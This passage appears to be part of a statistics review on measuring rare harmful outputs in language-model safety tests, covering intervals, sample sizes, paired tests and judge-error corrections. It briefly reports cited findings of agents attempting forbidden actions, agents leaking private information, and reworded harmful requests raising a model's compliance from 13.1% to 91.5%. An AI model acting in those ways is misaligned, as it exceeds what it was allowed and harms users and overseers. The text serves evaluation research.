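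The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test. After *k* harmful outputs in *n*, the distribution becomes Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½), and the interval is its middle 95%. By convention, the lower limit is 0 when *k* is 0. The prior favours rates near 0% and 100%, which makes the interval short when no outputs are harmful.

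The table applies all of them to the clean sample of 100 and to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B from the Hawkins study, which produced 15 toxic outputs in 2,400.

| 95% interval | 0 of 100 | 15 of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.31% to 0.94% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.38% to 1.03% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.35% to 1.03% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.47% | 0.37% to 1.00% |
| One-sided exact upper bound | 2.95% | 0.96% |

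The choice of method hardly matters with 15 harmful outputs, but with none it changes the upper limit by half. The Jeffreys interval is shorter, but it misses the true rate more often at some rates. For example, if the true rate is 2.5%, about 8% of samples of 100 outputs contain no harmful ones, and for each of those samples the Jeffreys interval ends just below 2.5%.

The Wilson interval has a different weakness when the count is one, because its lower limit can be too high. For one harmful output in 100, that limit is 0.18%, compared with 0.025% for Clopper-Pearson. A model with a true rate of 0.17% produces at least one harmful output in about 16% of such tests, and in all of those the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true rate. A single harmful output is weak evidence that the rate is above any particular small value.

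When a test finds no harmful outputs, no confidence interval can show that the true rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Clopper-Pearson intervals for repeated outputs from a single prompt. At one sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, the model produced no harmful outputs and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher temperature it produced four, and the limits jumped abruptly.

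### What simulations of small evaluations found

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples. The researchers drew true rates between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely, generated samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 data points, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 data points, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated confidence even in small samples, and the researchers recommend either. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

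The 92.5% figure understates the problem when harmful outputs are rare, because it averages over all the simulated rates and few of them were close to zero. For a true rate of 1% and 100 outputs, a direct calculation gives coverage of only about 63%, because the interval misses the true rate whenever the sample contains no harmful outputs.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the Python package evalstats, included more extreme rates. Its simulations used twelve pass rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100.

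| Method | Average share of intervals containing the true rate | Share in the worst case tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Arawjo recommends Wilson, and prefers it to Jeffreys mainly for consistency with the package's other methods, most of which aren't Bayesian. Both papers make a strong case against Wald and the bootstrap. Their preference for Wilson over Clopper-Pearson is less certain for toxicity rates, because the lowest rate in Arawjo's simulations was 2% and many current models are well below that. Clopper-Pearson is probably the safer choice for setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful outputs. It guarantees its confidence level, and when no harmful outputs are found, its upper limit is slightly lower than Wilson's.

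### How often a bad model passes

The equation behind the rule of three also gives the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful outputs passes a test by producing none. Kaur calls such a pass false certification. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, with probability 0.999^520, or 59.4%. It would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, with probability 73.1%.

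| True rate | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 1%, it takes 299 prompts to bring the probability of seeing none below 5%, and at a rate of 0.1% it takes 2,995. AdvBench is therefore large enough to detect a model that fails once in a hundred requests, but it would usually miss one that fails once in a thousand.

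A model with a harmful output rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result has a rate of 0.1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible that rate was before the test.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur deals with this by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is *p* or that it is half of *p*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test. For a clean result the ratio is

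[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

With 520 prompts and *p* at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, so the clean result barely changes the estimate. Even if the alternative is a model that never produces harm, the ratio is 0.594 (the false certification probability), and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 37%.

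For exactly one harmful output, the ratio is

2 × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^(*n* − 1).

The factor of 2 is there because a harmful output is twice as likely at the higher rate, and the rest accounts for the *n* − 1 harmless outputs. The table converts Kaur's ratios for 520 prompts into probabilities, starting from a 50% probability for the higher rate.

| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no harmful outputs | After one harmful output |
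|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

When harmful outputs are very rare, one failure is much stronger evidence than no failures, though it at most doubles the odds. The two results are equally strong evidence when *np* is about ln 2, or 0.69, where a model with the higher rate would have no failures half the time. For 520 prompts, this happens when the higher rate is 0.133%.

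Above the crossing rate, Kaur describes zero harmful outputs as stronger evidence than one, carrying 1.4 times as much at a rate of 1%, for example. This is correct but easy to misread. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so finding only one is also evidence for the lower rate, as the first row of the table shows. The paper acknowledges that one harmful output switches from favoring the higher rate to favoring the lower one, which happens at twice the crossing rate. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with zero harmful outputs the stronger evidence, only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

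The method also works for larger counts. Each harmful output doubles the likelihood of a 1% true rate relative to a 0.5% rate. Gemma's count of 15 harmful outputs in 2,400 is about five times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%.

A single harmful output can also show that the model is capable of the behavior, provided that the evaluator can reproduce it and the scorer is right. No number of clean outputs can rule out that capability. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of this proof with the weak evidence that a test with no harmful outputs gives about the rate, since the two concern different hypotheses.

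### Which claims a clean result supports

Kaur turns the formulas into a table of the number of clean outputs that each claim requires.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
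| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because ten clean outputs give an upper bound of 26%. How far the evidence must shift the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes 9,204 clean outputs, over four times as many as the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review. That review also covers the harder task of comparing two models.

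Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company. Anyone can recompute its table from the formulas above, so the conclusions don't require much trust in the author. It is less certain whether the formulas apply to a given test.

Their first assumption is that the outputs are independent. Test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's correction 520 prompts give only about as much information as 274 independent ones.

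Readers also need to know what the test counted. In the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

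The second assumption is that the scorer is fixed. The rate in the formulas is how often that scorer flags outputs, so a clean result bounds only the harm it can detect. Missing answers can also distort the rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety audit in which the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B often failed to reach a final answer. On one benchmark, 18.3% of the answers it gave were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

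### Prompts outside the test

These bounds apply to prompts like the ones in the test. Gemma's answers in the Hawkins study were fixed, so its count of 15 on those 2,400 prompts had no sampling noise. The interval of 0.38% to 1.03% is for other prompts drawn from the same sources in the same proportions.

For prompts from a different source than the test prompts, a clean result sets no limit on the rate of harmful outputs without some further assumption. Kaur proves this with a model that is harmful on one kind of request and harmless on every other. If that kind almost never appears in the test but makes up most of what users type, the test will usually be clean while the rate in use is close to 100%. The example is extreme, but test prompts do differ from ordinary ones. Kaur compared the wording of prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench (another set of harmful requests) and 9,089 real user queries.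 The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, because the queries were a sample of ordinary use.

Rewording harmful requests can change how often a model fulfills them. Latif and colleagues reported Wilson intervals for their audit, then tried harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of the same requests in the most effective style. Because they chose that style for its effectiveness, 91.5% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Still, a confidence interval around 13.1% couldn't have predicted the increase, because it accounts only for sampling error. A larger sample of the original requests would only have made the interval narrower.

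## How many outputs it takes to compare two near-zero rates

Comparing two models' near-zero rates takes many more outputs than putting an upper limit on one model's rate, because both measured rates have sampling noise and the difference between them is small.

An evaluator can work out the number in advance. Suppose the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the evaluator samples *n* independent outputs from each model. The usual formula is

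*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The term in square brackets measures sampling noise. To count as significant, a measured difference must lie at least *z*₁ standard errors from zero, where *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. *z*₂ is the extra distance, also in standard errors, needed to reach the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.85.

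If the second rate is half the first, the formula simplifies to *n* = 7.85 × (6/*p* − 5), where *p* is the baseline. For small *p* the 5 hardly matters, and *n* is about 47/*p*. Detecting the same relative reduction from a baseline ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many outputs.

| Baseline | Outputs per model to detect a halving | Expected harmful outputs in the two samples |
|---|---|---|
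| 20% | about 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 5% | about 900 | 45 and 23 |
| 1% | about 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% | about 471,000 | 47 and 24 |

Near zero, almost all of the information comes from the harmful outputs. The evaluator needs about 70 of them across the two samples (last column), and at a rate of 0.1%, it takes around 1,000 outputs to find one.

The number of outputs needed depends even more on the size of the reduction than on the baseline. With a baseline rate of 1%, detecting a 90% reduction takes about 1,060 outputs per model, while detecting a 20% reduction takes about 35,000.

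For a fixed *n*, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with the chosen power. With 2,400 outputs per model and a baseline of 0.6%, that is a rise to about 1.4% or a fall to about 0.1%. Many published tests are smaller. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of how often computer-using agents leak private information, could detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points with 117 cases and 17.2 points with 50. This was enough because some of the leakage rates it compared were 84 points apart. Tests of that size could not reliably detect any improvement in a model that fails 1% of the time, because its rate can't fall by more than one point.

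### Fifteen harmful outputs against nineteen

Suppose one model produces 15 harmful outputs in 2,400 and another produces 19, which is close to the result for Gemma and its abliterated version in the Hawkins study. The rates are 0.63% and 0.79%, so the difference is 0.17 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.00625 × 0.99375/2,400 + 0.00792 × 0.99208/2,400) = 0.0024,

or 0.24 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 0.64. The difference is 0.69 standard errors from zero, which gives a *p*-value of 0.49. Two equally harmful models would differ by at least this much in about half of all such tests.

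This result provides little evidence about whether the second model is worse. If the true rates were 0.6% and 0.8%, a test with 2,400 outputs per model would detect the difference only about 13% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power takes roughly 27,000 outputs per model, including about 164 harmful outputs from one and 218 from the other.

### Exact tests for small counts

The calculation above assumes the difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the counts are very small. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation. It takes the total number of harmful outputs as given and calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly as observed between two equally harmful models.

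When the samples are large and of equal size, and the two models have the same underlying rate, each harmful output is equally likely to have come from either model. Zero against five therefore has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, which is not significant, while zero against six is significant. The table extends the calculation to larger counts.

| Harmful outputs from one model | Smallest significant count from the other | *p*-value |
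|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 |

A model with 15 harmful outputs differs significantly from one with 5 or fewer, or from one with about 30 or more. For 15 against 19, Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.61, compared with 0.49 from the normal approximation.

Because counts are whole numbers, the false alarm rate of Fisher's test can rarely be exactly 5%. It stays below that, which makes the test somewhat less powerful. To detect a halving from 1%, an evaluator using the test needs about 8% more outputs than the 4,670 that the formula gives.

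### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur used simulation to estimate how often eight published test suites would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%, and AdvBench, with 520, had 22.6%. At a baseline of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

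These percentages match a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for a decrease. That test needs 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, compared with 4,670 for a two-sided test. With a two-sided test, the range from the formula above is roughly 10% to 47%.

The audit has limits, most of which Kaur acknowledges. It takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the same harm rate for all eight, though a real model's rate may be quite different on each. XSTest and SafetyBench supply the two ends of the reported range, but neither measures how often a model produces harmful text. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are more relevant, and they show that one pass through either suite would miss a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%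 about four times in five.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 520 outputs per model, the smallest difference that can be significant under Fisher's test is zero harmful outputs against six, or 1.15 percentage points. If the true difference is 0.5 points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.3. A developer who runs many small comparisons and reports the significant ones will therefore tend to publish exaggerated improvements.

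### When outputs are not independent

These numbers hold only if the outputs are independent. Sampling ten responses to each of 470 prompts gives 4,700 outputs, but they aren't independent, because a prompt that produces one harmful response is likely to produce another. Rewordings of the same request have the same problem.

The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of outputs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outputs in the same group. The correlation is 0 if outputs from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always receive the same label. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would carry as much information.

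When groups are large, even a weak correlation means that many more outputs are needed. With *ρ* at 0.1, groups of ten have a design effect of 1.9, so detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 8,900 outputs per model instead of 4,700. Groups of 25 have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

More responses per prompt still help, up to a point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 example by the researcher Miller in which sampling more responses to each question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. But extra responses reduce only the noise within each prompt. With *k* prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/*ρ*. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, five responses to each of 328 prompts are equivalent to about 547 independent outputs, and a thousand responses to each would be equivalent to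 no more than 656. To exceed that limit, the evaluator needs new prompts.

In Anthropic's disclosure about Claude 2, four of 328 prompts failed, but the failure rate depends heavily on whether we count prompts or responses. With five responses per prompt, those four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22% per response. Kaur notes that, according to the model card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were substantially correlated.

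This matters for comparisons because each extra response gives a prompt another chance to fail. If Anthropic had sampled one response per prompt, the expected number of failing prompts would have been between 0.8 and 4. Suppose another developer samples one response to each of the same 328 prompts and finds two failures. Its model would look twice as safe as Claude 2, but it could be more than twice as harmful per response.

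Estimating *ρ* is hard when harmful outputs are rare, because it is hard to tell from a few failures how they cluster. One way to avoid the estimate is to bootstrap whole groups, resampling prompts or families of prompts with all of their outputs. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHALLOWDEFEND* for models trained to resist harmful requests spread over a conversation, grouping the conversations by the harmful behavior the attacker wanted. This method needs enough failures in enough different groups, and it does not work when there are none.

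The other approach is to keep a single output from each group and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether AI agents attempted forbidden actions under different system prompts, running every configuration three times. Its significance test treated the three runs as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When the analysis was repeated with one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant. Those differences were large, with each model's full range between 21 and 57 points. When rates are near zero, discarding two-thirds of the outputs would usually leave too few failures to test.

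### Variation between training runs

Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can make two models trained with the same method behave differently. This is another source of noise when evaluating whether a training method makes models less harmful.

Fraser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in their fine-tuning study. They first gave the same model the full set of harmful requests five times, at a temperature of 0.7. The results varied enough between runs that chance could have changed a researcher's interpretation, and they generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The researchers then trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the random seed. The widest gap between seeds was from 73% to 82%, for the Llama model trained on Dolly. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful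 at the higher temperature, but a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

Sampling more outputs from the same two models can't remove the variation between training seeds. Suppose that seeds shift a model's true rate with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With 27,000 outputs from each model, a difference between 0.6% and 0.8% is about 2.8 standard errors if we count only sampling noise, but about 1.3 if we also count seed variation. The remedy is to train several models under each condition and compare the two groups of rates.

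The 0.1 points are only an illustration. Fraser and colleagues studied small models with failure rates far from zero, and seeds may well shift a near-zero rate by much less. Variation between seeds also doesn't matter to someone choosing between two finished models, because that decision depends on how those particular models behave.

### Giving both models the same prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harmful outputs. If each model receives different prompts, one may get more of these by chance. A paired design removes this source of noise by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their outputs prompt by prompt.

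McNemar's test is the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores prompts on which the two models received the same label and counts the discordant ones. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the first model was harmful and *c* the number on which only the second was. If the models are equally harmful, each discordant prompt is equally likely to fall on either side, so the exact *p*-value comes from the same coin-toss calculation as in Fisher's test. For larger counts, evaluators often use the approximation

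*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in model responses, applies to accuracy.

*FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from text they are given, provides an example with real counts. It ran DeepSeek-V3 on 902 items with two prompts. The model adopted the false answer only with the new prompt on 22 items, and only with the original prompt on five. The net rise was 17 items, or 1.9 percentage points, with an exact *p*-value of 0.002. The approximation gives a *χ*² of 9.48 and the same *p*-value. The other 875 items affect the percentage but not the test result.

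The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated across prompts. In the sample-size formula, the noise term becomes

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is now the correlation between the two models on the same prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of accuracy tests. The formula for unpaired samples asked for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

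Near zero, the saving could be similar, but only if the two models fail on the same prompts. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the correlation between their failures can't exceed 0.71, which it reaches when every prompt that draws a harmful output from the better model also draws one from the worse model. At that correlation, the test needs about 1,560 prompts. It needs about 2,470 at a correlation of 0.5, and the full 4,670 with no correlation.

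Pairing does not make the difference between 15 and 19 failures statistically significant. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the exact *p*-value is 0.61, the same as without pairing. If they shared ten failures, the discordant counts are five and nine, and the *p*-value is 0.42. Even if the second model failed on all 15 of the first model's prompts and four others, the discordant counts are zero and four, and the *p*-value is 0.125. Evaluators should still publish the discordant counts, because readers can't reconstruct a paired test from two overall rates.

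When there are several responses per prompt, an evaluator can calculate each model's share of harmful responses on every prompt and analyse the differences between those shares. Kotawala suggests a paired *t*-test or a bootstrap over prompts for graded scores like these. Neither method is reliable if only a few prompts have any harmful responses.

### Testing many categories

Safety reports often break results down by category, such as hate speech, weapons and self-harm. Testing each category separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

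The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Cartagena and Teixeira made 18 planned comparisons, so they required a *p*-value below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. All 18 comparisons were significant before correction, and 16 were after it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for biases that go unmentioned in models' reasoning, typically tested between 30 and 190 concepts per model, so its corrected thresholds are between about 0.0017 and 0.0003.

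The Holm procedure, which LLMAdBench uses, is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and detects at least as many differences.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the already large number of outputs needed. With ten categories, detecting a halving from 1% in each takes about 7,900 outputs per category from each model, or 79,000 per model. The smallest significant difference rises from zero harmful outputs against six to zero against nine. SORRY-Bench, the test that Fraser and colleagues used, has 44 categories of ten prompts each. With one response per prompt, a Bonferroni-corrected Fisher's test on a single category would require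 a change from no failures to eight out of ten. Results broken down this finely can suggest which categories to investigate, but they can't confirm a small change.

Evaluators can instead name one main comparison before the test and treat the rest as exploratory. FutureBench did this and left its exploratory *p*-values uncorrected. The approach preserves statistical power for the main comparison, provided that the evaluator doesn't later present the best-looking exploratory result as the main one.

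### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A developer may want to show that a change, such as making a model faster, did not make it more harmful. Finding no significant difference in a test is not enough to show this, because a smaller test is more likely to miss a real increase. If that result counted as proof, developers could pass more easily by collecting less data.

In Ma and colleagues' test on 516 conversations based on AdvBench, one of their models gave safe responses in 98.8% of cases and a competing method did so in 97.9%. Those rates correspond to six and 11 failures, for which Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.33. The researchers note that the intervals overlap and don't claim a clear lead. The data also don't show that the two are equally safe. If the true failure rates were 1.2% and 2.1%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 3,100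 conversations per model.

Two rates can also differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If two intervals of equal width only just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below 0.05. A single interval for the difference is clearer.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden actions did not detectably discourage agents from attempting them, and they handled this null result well. With about 252 runs in each group, the minimum detectable effect was between 10 and 13 percentage points, and they said a smaller deterrent effect was still possible. Their calculation assumed a baseline of 30%, so the minimum detectable effect for the same number of runs would be different if the baseline were near zero.

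The minimum detectable effect is useful here because it depends on the design. Some researchers instead calculate power after the test, using the observed difference. This observed power adds no information because it follows directly from the *p*-value. A difference exactly on the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%. In Kotawala's example, the accuracy of two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

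### Showing that a model is no worse

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model's harm rate is not unacceptably higher than the old one's. The developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable rise in the harm rate, and starts by assuming that the new model is worse by at least that much. The new model passes only if the data rule this out.

The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound for the new rate minus the old one and checks whether it is below the margin. If harmful outputs rise from 15 in 2,400 to 19 in 2,400, the upper bound is 0.17 + 1.645 × 0.24, or about 0.56 percentage points. The evaluator therefore can't rule out a rise of 0.5 points, which would nearly double the original rate.

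If the two models are in fact equally harmful, with rate *p*, the number of outputs required from each is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *d* is the margin. The value 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided. For a rate of 0.6% and a margin of 0.2 points, this gives about 18,400 outputs per model, with about 110 harmful outputs expected from each. The standard error of the difference is then 0.08 points, so the new model passes if its measured rate is no more than about 0.07 points higher. That allows it only about 12 more harmful outputs than the old model.

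| Largest acceptable rise from 0.6% | Outputs per model |
|---|---|
| 0.6 points, to 1.2% | about 2,000 |
| 0.2 points, to 0.8% | about 18,400 |
| 0.1 points, to 0.7% | about 74,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size, which gives developers a reason to choose a wide one, but the choice should depend on how much harm is acceptable. A margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 additional harmful outputs per million on prompts like those in the test. That may be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions that could help someone kill people. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model will pass if the margin can be widened afterward.

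These figures assume that both models have the same true rate of harmful outputs. If the new model's rate is 0.65% and the old model's is 0.6%, the new model is still within the 0.2-point margin, but showing this with 80% power takes about 34,000 outputs per model.

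## How scoring errors distort a rate near zero

These sample sizes are for a scorer that labels every output correctly. Real scorers make mistakes, and when nearly all outputs are harmless, a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones can produce more false alarms than there are harmful outputs.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a scorer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is *p*, the correct flags make up sensitivity × *p* of all outputs. Harmless outputs make up the other 1 − *p*, and the scorer wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

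measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

False alarms raise the floor of the measured rate above zero. A model that never produced anything harmful would still have a measured rate of 1 − specificity.

If a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 0.5%, 50 of every 10,000 outputs are harmful. A scorer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 harmless outputs. The measured rate is therefore about 1.45%, and only 31% of the flagged outputs are harmful. If an intervention halves the true rate to 0.25%, the correct flags fall to about 22, but the false alarms stay at about 100. The measured rate falls by only 15%, to 1.22%.

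Detecting this halving with 80% power would take about 9,400 outputs per model with a perfect scorer and about 42,000 with the imperfect one, based on the formula for comparing two rates. The table gives the same calculation for other scorers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate before | Measured rate after | Harmful share of flagged outputs before | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
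| 100% | 100% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 100% | 9,400 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.30% | 0.15% | 100% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.55% | 0.32% | 82% | 13,500 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.45% | 1.22% | 31% | 42,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 5.43% | 5.21% | 8% | 175,000 |

When harmful outputs are rare, false alarms obscure a change in their rate more than misses do. A scorer that misses 40% of harmful outputs but never raises a false alarm needs less than half as many outputs to detect the same change as one that misses 10% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold for a flag usually means more misses and fewer false alarms. Near zero, that is often a good trade, unless the additional harmful outputs missed are the ones that matter most.

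Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much scoring errors distort a rate near zero. The scorer in the example labels 99.0% of outputs correctly, but a scorer that never flagged anything would label 99.5% correctly.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring errors push a low rate up and a high rate down. False alarms and misses cancel when the true rate equals the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the false alarm and miss rates. For the example scorer, that is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, so its measured rate is too high for any model whose true rate is below that.

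### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for judge models:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the scorer's false alarm rate on harmless text. The denominator, Youden's *J*, rescales the result. In the example, *J* is 0.89, and the formula corrects a measured rate of 1.445% to the true rate of 0.5%.

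The correction works if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. Near zero, a mistake about sensitivity has little effect, since using 80% instead of 90% only raises the corrected rate from 0.5% to 0.56%. A mistake about specificity has a much larger effect. Using 99.5% instead of 99% raises the corrected rate to 1.06%, and using 98.5% lowers it to −0.06%.

Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses the correction when checking whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimates specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates are negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which estimates how often pairs of review comments are similar, replaces any negative result with zero. This avoids impossible rates but biases the average of repeated tests upward, and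 two models that both score zero can't be ranked.

When the scorer flags nothing, the correction doesn't help, because its numerator becomes specificity − 1, which can't be positive. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model reported a 0% defect rate for a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which people confirmed 23 defects. An evaluator who knows the scorer's sensitivity can still get an upper bound on the true rate *p* by dividing the rule-of-three bound by the sensitivity, because the measured rate is at least sensitivity × *p*. For *n* unflagged outputs, this gives 3.3/*n* at 90% sensitivity but 15/*n* at 20%. Measuring the sensitivity takes human labels.

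### Uncertainty about specificity

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the scorer have labelled. Suppose it has *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful outputs, and the scorer alone labels *n* others. Writing *q* for the measured rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

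[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

When *p* is close to zero, (1 − *p*)² is almost 1 and *p*² is almost 0, so the corrected rate takes on nearly all the uncertainty about specificity and almost none of the uncertainty about sensitivity. With 42,000 machine-labelled outputs and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.36 percentage points, and specificity accounts for 96% of the variance. The 95% interval around 0.5% runs from below zero to 1.2%, and more machine labels would barely narrow it.

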